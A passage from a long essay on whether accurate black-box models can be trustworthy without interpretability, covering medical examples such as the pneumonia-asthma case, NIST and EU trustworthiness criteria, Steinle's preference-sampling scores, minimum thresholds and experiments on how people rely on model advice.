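Durán accepts that reliability can be local and temporary. When hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, only a fraction of its outputs matched or came close to the local doctors' best diagnoses. Durán also says that an algorithm becomes unreliable if its failures persist, but somebody has to notice the failures first. An interpretable model would also go out of date, but a doctor who could see that it added points for that postcode, and who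 knew that the factory had closed, could ask for those points to be removed.

### Goals nobody wrote down

The asthma model described earlier met the terms of its contract because its predictions were correct. But the contract did not include something else the hospital wanted, which was a model that would not lead it to withdraw the extra care patients with asthma were getting. Neither 300 nor 30,000 correct predictions would have revealed this problem.

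Shen grants that interpretability works better when contracts are vague. Someone who can read a model may see that it is unfair before working out which definition of fairness it violates. Shen still thinks this is the wrong order, and that developers should state what they want and then build a model to match. That is good practice, but *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* notes that there are several formal measures of fairness and that no model can satisfy them all. Even a careful developer will therefore have to leave something out, and may not know what has been left out.

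Some of the goals a model leaves out are the patient's. Véliz and colleagues describe a black box that recommends a course of chemotherapy. Its recommendation may reflect a judgement about how much pain is worth enduring for a longer life, which neither the doctor nor the patient can check. Durán and Jongsma had argued that the problem in such cases is the lack of choice rather than the opacity. They proposed that the system rank several treatments, with their risks, and leave the decision to the patient. A ranking helps, but its order may reflect the same hidden judgement.

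They also argue that a reliable prediction does not settle what to do. Suppose a system correctly warns that a premature baby is at higher risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects, and both would be putting safety first. On this account, the system's reliability justifies believing the warning, but acting on it requires a further judgement, which a doctor can make without knowing how the system works.

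### One patient

A low failure rate is an average. According to *Explainability in medicine in an era of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, accuracy can justify using a system for a whole group of patients but cannot reveal when it is wrong about one of them. Suppose one patient in 200 has a rare liver condition, and dose-AI gets the dose wrong for exactly those patients. Its overall failure rate is only 0.5%, well within the 1% bound. A random sample of 300 patients would have a 22% chance of including nobody with the condition, and dose-AI's record would then be perfect.

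The same is true of a human specialist's record and a scorecard's. A scorecard with five inputs ignores everything else about the patient, so it could make the same mistake, but a doctor can see that liver function is not among the inputs and adjust the dose. The doctor cannot tell whether a black box that receives the whole medical record has taken liver function into account.

In their reply to critics, Durán and Jongsma say doctors should at least understand the input data and its quality, and be able to judge whether an output is reasonable. This is realistic for a dose, since an oncologist would notice one ten times too high. It is much harder for a five-year cancer risk, because the doctor may have no estimate of similar quality to compare with the model's. Durán and Jongsma also accept a suggestion that a system could report how uncertain it is about each case. Such a report would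 help this patient only if the system is less certain about people with the liver condition, which also needs testing.

### Independent checks

In *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, Doboszewski and Elder (2026) examine black hole imaging, where nobody can check the results by direct observation. The Event Horizon Telescope combines data from radio dishes around the world, but the data are so sparse that many different images fit them. The analysis is also slow. An image published in 2024 used observations from 2018. Machine learning could shorten the delay. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can rely on an opaque method only if other methods independently check its results. With such checks, they see little need for explanations.

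They are more worried about the simulations of hot gas around the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way. Researchers do not fully understand these simulations, and some proposed uses of machine learning would depend on them. A second method that relied on the same simulations would not be a fully independent check, because an error in the simulations could affect both methods.

Doboszewski and Elder suggest that if opaque methods can be shown to be reliable in such a difficult field, they can plausibly be shown to be reliable in many ordinary fields too. Medicine is easier in some ways, because a biopsy can often settle what a scan shows. But Steinle's question concerns black boxes that are much better than the alternatives, and in those cases the available check may be a worse model.

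A less accurate model can still be a useful check on a more accurate one. Suppose the hospital runs its black box alongside its scorecard. Of every 10,000 patients, the black box is wrong about 1,000 and the scorecard about 2,000, including 500 patients both get wrong. The two would disagree about 2,000 patients, and the black box would be right about 1,500 of them and the scorecard about 500. If doctors reviewed every disagreement, they would see half of the black box's errors. They would miss the other 500, because both models make them.

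## Philosophical arguments for making interpretability a condition

If a black box and a scorecard both learned an error from the same hospital's records, testing them on more records from that hospital will not expose the error. Some computer scientists and philosophers conclude that a black box can be less trustworthy than a less accurate model that people can read. A large performance gap strengthens some of their reasons and weakens others.

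### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. On one dataset, a neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. The team chose logistic regression anyway, which makes this a rare real case of Steinle's problem.

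The team had also been testing a method that was less accurate than the network but produced readable rules. They were alarmed when it produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls asking the project's doctors about the rule. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

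Testing would not have revealed the danger of using this pattern to send patients home. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 of every 1,000 asthma patients die with intensive care and 200 would die if sent home. A model that gives these patients a 5% risk is perfectly calibrated on the hospital's records, in which they all received intensive care. But a hospital that sent them home because of that prediction would cause 150 extra deaths for every 1,000 patients.

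The team assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients, but they rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed fixing. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. Logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but the team could correct it by changing one number.

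Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to another of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients, and fitted a generalized additive model with some terms for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. Its curves showed the asthma pattern again, as well as a lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. The original project had missed these two patterns, which may have the same cause as the asthma one. The predicted risk also jumped at ages 67 and 86, and the researchers could only guess whether this reflected retirement, a change in how doctors treat the very old, or chance. The neural network had led logistic regression by only about 0.02 on this dataset, so the gap the additive model closed was small. The researchers report no additive model for the dataset where the network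 led by 0.09.

The best reply is that although a readable model found the flaw, a hospital can benefit from such a model without deploying it. The hospital could train an additive model to look for dangerous patterns, correct them in the black box and deploy the black box. This works for patterns that the additive model can learn, but a much more accurate black box has probably learned others, and some of those could be dangerous too. They may even account for part of its higher accuracy, since predicting that asthma patients will survive improves a model's score on the test data.

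If using the model will change the treatment that produced its data, a large performance gap therefore strengthens this argument. The argument is much weaker when the predictions don't affect treatment. Caruana points out that an insurer estimating future costs would be right to use the asthma pattern. A randomised trial could also expose such a flaw without anyone inspecting the model, although some patients might be harmed first.

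Test data can also mislead outside medicine. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a comparison of black boxes and economic models for predicting how people value lotteries. The black boxes predicted better on data from the same source as their training data, but worse on data from other sources. The economic models had the advantage when the new data involved different lotteries. Those models start from a theory of how people choose, so their advantage may come more from the theory than from their readability.

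### Checking and contesting a decision

A person refused a loan may want to know whether the lender relied on a false entry, or how to make a stronger application next time. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* gives both as reasons for demanding an explanation. Rudin argues that a judge may know something important that is not in the database, but cannot tell how far to adjust a black box's estimate to allow for it. The COMPAS score, for instance, ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Rudin also describes procedural unfairness in which two identical defendants receive different decisions because a clerk mistyped one of their forms.

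Much of this does not require an interpretable model. A lender can show applicants the data it holds on them, correct any mistakes and run the black box again. A court can publish the list of inputs so that judges know what is missing. An article on Verfassungsblog, a site about constitutional law, argues that public agencies should keep the standard that applies to human decisions. The agency would give its reasons in ordinary language, tell people how to appeal, and remain responsible for the decision even if an algorithm helped make it.

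The reasons given for a decision have to be the real ones. If an official refuses a benefit because of a black box's score and then writes a justification, the applicant can contest the justification but not what produced the score. An applicant with 1,000 recorded inputs may also not know which to check. With a scorecard, the applicant can see that a missed payment lowered the score by 20 points and check that entry first.

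Greater accuracy does not help a person whom the model has wronged, so the case for letting people check their data and appeal holds however large the performance gap is. The case for requiring an interpretable model is weaker. Suppose a black box wrongly refuses 500 of every 10,000 loan applicants and an interpretable scorecard wrongly refuses 1,000. Even if nobody wins an appeal against the black box, the scorecard leaves more people wrongly refused unless at least half of the 1,000 appeal and win. If fewer do, a lender could defend the scorecard only by valuing a fair procedure for its own sake.

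### Incomplete goals

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) trace the need for interpretability to what they call incompleteness. People often cannot state everything they want from a system, so no score can measure all of it. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty because engineers who are unsure where a missile is can calculate how unsure they are and plan around it, but nobody can do this for a goal they have left out.

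Their examples include a medical system that aims to control cholesterol but ignores whether patients will follow the treatment, a car that nobody can test in every situation, and a lender who wants to be fair but cannot define fairness completely. They argue that explanations are one way to make the effects of such omissions visible.

Reading the model helps only with some omissions. Anyone can tell from the cholesterol system's stated objective that it ignores patients' behaviour, without knowing how the system works. Even a careful reader might miss other omissions. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* mentions crime forecasts that police use to decide where to send officers. More officers in a neighbourhood may make more arrests there, which then appear to confirm the forecast. A short, readable formula could produce the same cycle. Reading the model is most useful when the omission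 affects what the model learns, as it did with asthma.

Doshi-Velez and Kim supply the strongest reply themselves. They say that a system does not need to provide explanations if its errors have no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem well enough and validated the system in real use. They cite aircraft collision avoidance as an example. Years of use can reveal forgotten goals, because people complain when a system violates them.

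For a new system, the argument still holds when the black-box model performs much better, because the score used to compare the models leaves out the same goals. A ten-point lead in predicting cholesterol is not evidence that patients will take their pills. The argument weakens as people gain experience with the system, provided that someone is looking for the right kinds of failure.

### What doctors do with a prediction

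London, who defends black boxes by comparing them with drugs, wrote that a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" without proof of compensating benefits. In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply that a blanket preference for accuracy could also be lethal, because a diagnosis helps a patient only if someone acts on it properly. They cite research showing that experts are especially likely to reject an algorithm's advice if it seems opaque, even when following it would give better results. A less accurate model that doctors understand and use might therefore save more lives.

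How much accuracy this could justify giving up depends on how often doctors follow each model. In the earlier hospital example, unaided doctors are wrong about 25% of patients, the scorecard about 20% and the black box about 10%. Suppose that doctors follow a model in a share u of cases, whether or not its advice is good, and otherwise decide for themselves. The model then reduces the error rate by

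u × (25% − the model's error rate)

Following the black box lowers doctors' error rate by 15 percentage points, and following the scorecard lowers it by five. The scorecard therefore prevents more errors overall only if doctors follow it more than three times as often. If they follow the black box in more than a third of cases, the scorecard prevents fewer errors even if they always follow it. If the black box were instead wrong about 18% of patients, the scorecard would prevent more errors if doctors followed it more than 1.4 times as often.

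This argument therefore weakens as the performance gap grows, though it can still hold if doctors mostly ignore the black box. It would be stronger if being able to read the scorecard helped doctors reject its bad advice, which experiments could test. Hatherley and colleagues also note that there was little evidence that even the most accurate medical AI improved patients' health. That is a good reason to run trials, but it doesn't suggest that an interpretable model would do better in them.

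Another objection is that hospitals should try to change doctors' habits before they give up accuracy. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* warns that a demand for transparency may be "simply a concession to institutional biases against new methods". Hatherley and colleagues accept that the preference for interpretability might be a prejudice, but say that designers have to allow for it if it is common enough. Patients may not share it. In a citizens' jury study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, participants were less inclined to put interpretability before accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. Hatherley and colleagues also accept that the risks of black boxes may eventually become low enough to justify using them.

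### Whether an explanation can fill the gap

A hospital that cannot interpret its black-box model might add a second model to explain each prediction. Rudin argues that the hospital would then have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. She also argues that if 10% of the explanations are wrong and nobody knows which, the hospital can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

The conclusion is convincing for the explanations but not for the black box, because inaccurate explanations do not make its predictions less accurate. If the hospital trusted the black box because it performed well in testing, it still has that reason. It has lost its reason for trust only if it was relying on the explanations.

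Even an accurate explanation may leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two maps of the parts of a dog photograph that a network used. One is meant to explain why the picture might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute, but they look almost identical. Hatherley and colleagues add that explaining how a model reached a judgement does not establish that the judgement is good. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic and colleagues caution against requiring post-hoc explanations. They call the false sense of insight these explanations produce "ersatz understanding", a phrase quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*.

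Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021), argue that thorough testing is a better reason to rely on a medical model than an explanation of what it did for one patient. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which reports a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit systems for flaws and biases. This is a sensible use of imperfect explanations, because an auditor can investigate ten suspicious patterns and discard the false ones, whereas a doctor with one patient may act on a false one. Auditing remains necessary even after thorough validation, which can miss a flaw like the asthma pattern when the test data share it.

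*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, September 2026) measured how much explanations convey. Selbæk and Hammer turned each explanation into a predictor by adding up the effects it gives for each input. If the explanation described the black box well, this sum should reproduce the black box's predictions on new data. They tested four kinds of black box on 13 real datasets and reported the average AUC for the eight with yes-or-no outcomes.

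| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black boxes, average of four kinds | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP, which divides each prediction among the inputs | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from curves of the average prediction for each input | 0.890 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer think these results are some evidence against Rudin's view, because a user of the black box keeps its extra accuracy and can learn nearly as much about the task from the best explanations as from the additive model.

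Their datasets do not show what happens when the gap is large. The additive model is only 0.017 behind, so a hospital that accepted a loss of 0.02 could use it. The eight datasets are also small, with 270 to 5,404 rows, and consist mostly of numerical measurements. The researchers excluded a credit dataset because too many of its inputs had only two values. They also tested no tabular foundation models. Because 0.917 is an average, the best black box on each dataset may have had a larger lead.

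A large gap would probably make these explanations less informative, because they would leave out the patterns that make the black box more accurate. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black boxes' remaining lead to interactions between inputs, which a sum of separate effects cannot convey. In the earlier example of two drugs that cancel each other out, a black box could predict every recovery without noise. But each drug's average effect would be zero, so the explanation would make it look as if neither drug mattered. A curve for the pair of drugs would solve this case, but not one that depended on ten inputs at once.

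Choosing a good explanation is also difficult. When Selbæk and Hammer deliberately damaged explanations, the damaged version usually scored better than the original on two of the five established quality measures they tested. They add that an explanation can contain a lot of information and still be incomprehensible. They also note that their results do not show whether people can audit or contest a decision.

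### Whether machines face a double standard

Human experts are not easy to inspect either. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) raises the concern that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. People are often mistaken about their own motives and invent reasons afterwards, so a doctor's account of a diagnosis may also be a post-hoc explanation. Researchers whose work was covered in a British Psychological Society article reached a similar conclusion and warned that demanding more transparency from accurate algorithms than from less accurate people might harm social welfare. The article added that the algorithms' greater accuracy needs clear evidence in each field.

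Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a double standard in two kinds of situation. One possible reason for this is that machines can fail in unexpected ways. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* describes networks that misclassify an image after changes too small for a person to see. A colleague can guess when a tired doctor is likely to make mistakes, but may be unable to predict when a network will.

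Another possible argument for requiring interpretability is that copies of a model all make the same mistakes. Suppose each doctor misdiagnoses 1% of patients, and doctors' mistakes are independent. Two doctors would both misdiagnose only about one patient in 10,000, so a second opinion is valuable. If every hospital uses the same model, a patient it misdiagnoses will get the same wrong answer everywhere. This justifies more testing and monitoring of a model than of any one doctor, but it applies to a widely used interpretable scorecard as much as to a black box.

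The double-standard objection matters only when the alternative to the black box is a person. If a hospital is choosing between a black box and a scorecard, it doesn't matter that doctors are opaque. But when every interpretable model performs badly, the alternative may be an unaided doctor, and the objection becomes stronger as the black box's lead over the doctor grows. A hospital that rejected the black box only because nobody can follow its reasoning would be choosing a less accurate decision-maker whose reasoning is also partly hidden. Patients can, however, question a doctor and hold them responsible, which they cannot do with a model. The hospital could preserve some of that accountability by making a named doctor answer for each decision that relies on the black box.

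## Trustworthiness as a list of characteristics, and scores built on it

Public bodies in the United States and the European Union define trustworthiness as a set of characteristics that includes interpretability. Their position falls between those of the philosophers above who leave interpretability out of the definition and those who make it decisive. Steinle agrees with the public bodies, and objects that the interpretability-first rule ignores fairness, privacy and security. When a black box performs much better than an interpretable model, this view seems to offer a way to choose between them by scoring both on every characteristic and comparing the totals.

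### The NIST and EU lists

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives its list in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness*, a chapter of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The European list comes from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which a High-Level Expert Group wrote. Both lists are voluntary guidance, and separate laws set binding duties. The table pairs similar entries where they exist.

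| NIST | European Commission's expert group |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Technical robustness and safety |
| Safe | Human agency and oversight |
| Secure and resilient | Societal and environmental well-being |
| Accountable and transparent | Accountability |
| Explainable and interpretable | Transparency |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy and data governance |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness |

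NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics and calls them "a necessary condition of trustworthiness". This rules out an interpretable model that predicts badly, but accuracy alone is not enough. NIST describes "accurate but opaque and uninterpretable systems" as undesirable, along with systems that are secure and transparent but inaccurate. It says an organisation that has to choose between the two should base its decision on the values at stake, be able to justify it, and consider whether AI is the right tool at all.

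NIST uses "interpretable" more loosely than Rudin does. For NIST, interpretability concerns what an output means given the system's purpose, and developers can often improve it by describing why the system made a prediction. A black box with a post-hoc explanation could therefore get some credit for interpretability, even if the explanation misdescribed what the model computed. NIST also warns that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system is accurate, secure or fair. If so, opacity lowers one of the seven scores and makes the other six less certain.

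The EU expert group explicitly allows for black boxes, accepting that an explanation of a particular output "is not always possible". It names traceability and auditability among the measures that can take its place. Traceability means keeping records of the data and steps behind an output, and auditability means letting others assess the algorithm, its data and its design. A hospital could use these records to find a clerk's typing mistake or discover that accuracy had fallen on one ward. But they would have revealed the asthma pattern only if an auditor had thought to look for it.

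Neither body has since changed its position on interpretability. In July 2020 the expert group turned its guidelines into a checklist for self-assessment. NIST is revising its framework, and in the AI Action Plan of July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In August 2026 NIST also published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method for designing tests around an organisation's own objectives.

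*U-Trustworthy Models* (Vashistha and Farahi, 2024) defines trustworthiness without a list of characteristics. It calls a model trustworthy for a class of decisions if no other model could lead to better expected results. It proves that a model meets this definition if it ranks all cases in the correct order of risk and the decision is whether to act on everyone above some cut-off. The paper recommends AUC as the measure, so a black box with an AUC of 0.92 would count as more trustworthy than a scorecard with 0.80.

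They also conclude that such a model does not need calibration, which is true only if somebody finds the right cut-off for its scores. If doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, and the model ranks patients perfectly but halves every risk, they will miss everyone whose true risk is between 20% and 40%.

### How preference sampling works

Steinle's method, preference sampling, turns a table of scores into one number per model. Steinle compares it to a hiring panel whose members value different qualities. Each recommends one candidate, and the candidate with the most recommendations gets the job. The method has five steps:

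1. Score every model on every characteristic, with higher scores being better.
2. Draw a random set of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to 1.
3. Multiply each model's scores by the weights and add up the results.
4. Award the draw to the model with the highest total.
5. Repeat this thousands of times. A model's trustworthiness score is the share of draws it wins.

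The user controls the weights through a setting called alpha, which has one number for each characteristic. With [1, 1, 1], every way of dividing the weight is equally likely. With [5, 3, 3], the first characteristic gets 45% of the weight on average. Multiplying all three numbers by ten doesn't change the averages but keeps each draw closer to them, which suits a more confident user.

One set of weights in the paper puts 60% on three kinds of robustness and divides the rest among five other characteristics. With these weights, GPT-4 scores 71.9, GPT-3.5 scores 71.8 and Llama 2 scores 69.7. GPT-4 would count as the sole winner of that draw, despite leading by only 0.1. Steinle acknowledges that the method ignores margins and may undervalue a model that often comes a close second.

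### Results on older language models

Steinle tried the method on published scores from two sets of tests for language models. The TrustLLM scores covered 21 models and six characteristics, and the DecodingTrust scores covered eight models and eight characteristics. All of these models have since been replaced by much newer ones, so the results are useful only for judging the method.

With no preference among characteristics, GPT-4 won about 45% of draws on TrustLLM, and Llama 2 won 56% on DecodingTrust. A preference for robustness favoured GPT-4 on both benchmarks, with 94.0% and 81.2% of draws, while a preference for privacy favoured Llama 2 on both, with 87.7% and 91.5%. A small change in preference could alter the winner. On TrustLLM, raising the alpha for privacy from 1 to 2, which raises its average weight from 17% to 29%, put Llama 2 ahead with 44% of draws.

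Steinle also compared preference sampling with Pareto optimality, which keeps every model that no other model beats on all characteristics. It kept most of the models, 11 of 21 on TrustLLM and seven of eight on DecodingTrust. Only five of those 11 and four of those seven ever came first in preference sampling, even after 100 million draws. Steinle concluded that the others should not count as trustworthy, because hardly any preferences would favour them.

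Some of the models that never won a draw under preference sampling were good all-rounders. Baidu's ERNIE was one of them, though it came second of the 21 models when Steinle averaged the TrustLLM scores. Open-Assistant came 17th on the average but won 9.8% of draws, helped by the best fairness score. A hospital might well prefer ERNIE for its all-round performance.

Neither set of tests scores interpretability. TrustLLM lists transparency as a characteristic but does not score it, so Steinle never used the method to address what to do when black boxes perform much better than interpretable models.

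### A black box against an interpretable model

An example with invented scores shows what would happen. A black box scores 0.92 on performance and 0.20 on interpretability, and an interpretable model scores 0.80 and 0.90. If performance gets a weight of w, interpretability gets 1 − w, and the black box wins when

0.92w + 0.20(1 − w) > 0.80w + 0.90(1 − w)

This simplifies to 0.12w > 0.70(1 − w), or w > 0.854. With alpha at [1, 1], every value of w from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the black box wins 14.6% of draws and the interpretable model wins 85.4%. A user who cares more about performance could set alpha to [5, 1], which gives performance 83% of the weight on average. The black box would then win about 55% of draws.

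The 85.4% figure comes mostly from the scales, so it isn't strong support for the interpretable model. The models' interpretability scores differ by 0.70 and their performance scores by only 0.12, so interpretability decides the result unless performance has nearly all the weight. If performance means accuracy, a difference of 0.12 is 1,200 extra errors per 10,000 patients. Interpretability has no agreed unit, so nobody can say what a difference of 0.70 means.

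Other scales are just as reasonable and give different answers:

| How the tester sets the scales | Draws the black box wins |
|---|---|
| Scores as given | 14.6% |
| Performance is AUC, with 0.5 (chance) counted as zero | 25.5% |
| Each characteristic rescaled so the worst model gets 0 and the best gets 1 | 50.0% |
| The same rescaling, with a useless third model included | 22.2% |

With two models, rescaling from 0 to 1 gives each of them half the draws whenever each is better at one thing. The black box would win half whether it led on performance by 0.12 or by 0.001. Rescaling therefore discards the size of the performance gap, which is what Steinle's question is about.

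The useless third model scores 0.50 on performance and 0.20 on interpretability, so it never wins, but it lowers the bottom of the performance scale from 0.80 to 0.50. The interpretable model's performance score of 0.80 now counts as 0.71 instead of 0, and the black box loses more than half of its wins.

Even without rescaling, a model's score depends on which other models it is compared with. If the hospital added a second black box with scores of 0.93 and 0.12, the first black box's share would fall from 14.6% to 3.5%. Steinle noticed the same effect in the real data, where some draws may have gone to GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4, and suggested that voting theory might help.

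A more serious problem for a measure of trustworthiness is that halving all four original scores would not change how often each model wins. The black box would still win 14.6% of draws, even though its performance would be only 0.46. The hospital can use preference sampling to rank the available models, but not to judge whether any of them is good enough to use.

### Minimum thresholds

A weighted sum also lets a strength in one characteristic offset a weakness in another. With equal weights, the black box's total is 0.56. If the interpretable model's accuracy fell to 0.23, far worse than random guessing on a yes-or-no question, its total would still be higher, at 0.565. NIST's condition that a system must first be valid and reliable would exclude such a model.

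*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proves that with any weighted average, a system that fails on a critical characteristic can outscore one that does not. Suppose the critical characteristic has 20% of the weight. A system that scores 0 on it and 1 on everything else gets 0.80, which beats a system that scores 0.70 throughout. The paper concludes that a composite score may be used to rank systems that already meet the minimum conditions, but should not be used to decide whether they meet them.

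*Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) reaches a similar position from political philosophy. It draws on Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who hold that a good life needs several separate things and that more of one does not make up for a lack of another. Each condition of trustworthiness would then have its own threshold, set according to the risks and the people affected. Steinle accepts that context can impose hard limits and gives the example of an intrusion alarm, whose warnings are worthless if they come too late. But preference sampling has no step for applying such limits.

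Thresholds can select models that weighted sums never would. Suppose the hospital also has a partly interpretable model that scores 0.85 on performance and 0.50 on interpretability. Neither of the other models beats it on both, so it is Pareto-optimal, but it loses every draw. The interpretable model beats it when performance has less than 85.4% of the weight, and the black box beats it when performance has more. This contradicts Steinle's expectation that, with enough draws, every Pareto-optimal model would win at least one.

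| Minimum performance | Minimum interpretability | Models that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.10 | All three |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | Black box |
| 0.84 | 0.40 | Partly interpretable model |
| 0.75 | 0.60 | Interpretable model |
| 0.90 | 0.40 | None |

As with Shen's formula, the answer to Steinle's question depends on where the hospital sets the standard. But with thresholds, the hospital must state what it needs, ideally before it knows which model will benefit, and it can conclude that no model is acceptable. The EU group's substitutes suggest a more flexible condition, under which a model must be either interpretable or open to thorough audit, so a black box could qualify.

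Thresholds also have a weakness, because tiny differences can decide the result. If the minimum accuracy is 0.90, a model whose true accuracy is 0.91 will fail about one time in eight when the hospital tests it on 1,000 patients.

Some scores combine the two approaches. *AgentAudit* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI agents, adds ten weighted scores into a total out of 100, but caps the total at 30 if any of three critical scores, including security, is 29.9 or lower. Another of the three, which measures whether the agent keeps to its expected steps, has the lowest weight of all ten. The low weight is consistent with the cap because a small improvement in something may be worth little even when a complete failure is unacceptable.

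The same cap would have large effects if applied to interpretability. Suppose performance has 90% of the weight and all scores are out of 100. Without the cap, the black box gets 84.8 and the interpretable model 81. With the cap, the black box gets 30. If its developer then persuaded an assessor to raise its interpretability score from 20 to 30, its total would jump to 85.8. The total would therefore depend heavily on a characteristic that nobody has an agreed way to measure.

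Economists who combine measures of national wellbeing have the same difficulty. *Conditions and methods for creating composite indices of sustainable and inclusive wellbeing* (2026) reviews their methods. Taking a country's lowest score, or excluding countries below a threshold, stops strengths from offsetting weaknesses. Other kinds of average only limit the offsetting. For example, if the hospital raised each score to the power of its weight and multiplied the results, the black box would win 8.5% of draws instead of 14.6%. According to the review, somebody has to choose weights, thresholds or other settings for all these methods.

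### The value choices behind the numbers

Those settings are judgements about what matters and to whom. Extra errors harm patients, while the benefits of a readable model may go partly to doctors, auditors or the hospital's lawyers. NIST notes that measurements can reveal a trade-off without showing how to resolve it, and leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement. Someone told that the interpretable model is "85.4% trustworthy" would not see that judgement unless they knew how the hospital had set the scales.

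Drawing the weights at random still requires a judgement about how much each characteristic matters, because someone has to choose alpha. With alpha at [1, 1], interpretability gets more weight than performance in half the draws. Participants in the citizens' jury study were less willing to prioritise interpretability in healthcare than elsewhere, so a hospital that left alpha at [1, 1] might be going against its own patients' preferences.

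Fazelpour questions whether a model's scores measure the values people care about, which any choice of weights assumes. People usually want interpretability because it serves something else, such as safety, fair procedures or public accountability. Likewise, a hospital wants accurate decisions, and an accurate model is only one way to get them. Babic and colleagues suggest putting accuracy first in diagnosis but giving some of it up for procedural fairness when allocating scarce resources. Fazelpour objects that giving up some of the model's accuracy need not make the resulting decisions less accurate, and may even improve both their accuracy and their procedural fairness.

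A hospital could therefore give a black box 0.20 for interpretability and overlook that patients can check their data and appeal, or give a scorecard 0.80 for performance and overlook that doctors using it catch many of its mistakes. Fazelpour also criticises a common division of labour in which ethicists choose between values and engineers then build a model to match. Choices about what to predict, how to test the model and how staff will use it also involve values.

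To avoid these problems, the hospital could score the decisions doctors make with each model instead of the models themselves. The performance score would then already include any benefit that interpretability brings to those decisions, so weighting interpretability separately for that benefit would count the benefit twice. Interpretability would have its own weight only for its other benefits, such as letting patients contest a decision.

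## Experiments on how people use and choose between models

Researchers have to watch people use a model to score the decisions doctors make with it. These experiments test Hatherley and colleagues' argument that a less accurate model might save more lives if doctors understand it and act on it properly. They also test the more general hope that people who can understand a model will follow it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.

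Researchers measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. Stated trust is how much trust people report on a questionnaire. Correct reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Decision quality is how often the final decision is right, or how close it is to the right answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of these measures, lists two common measures of correct reliance: how often people switch to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and how often they keep their own answer when only they are right.

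*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment with dermatologists, shows why both are necessary. When the dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 487 of 569 cases, or 85.6%. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in only 139 of 1,384 cases, or 10%. Because they mostly ignored the AI, the 85.6% is weak evidence of good judgement. Across these cases, they gained 139 correct answers from the advice and lost 82, a net gain of 57. Following the AI every time would have gained them 1,384 and lost them 569, a net gain of 815.

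### Catching a readable model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 online participants predicted apartment prices with help from a linear regression. Some participants could see the model's coefficients, and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight inputs, but the two versions were almost equally accurate and gave the same predictions for nearly all the apartments. Any difference in participants' behaviour therefore came mainly from how the researchers presented the model.

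In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who could see the two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict. They reported more confidence in the model than people with the eight-input black box did, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. On typical apartments, people with any version of the model predicted better than people without one, but worse than the model itself.

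The researchers also included apartments that the model badly overpriced. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. People who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, gave the same result.

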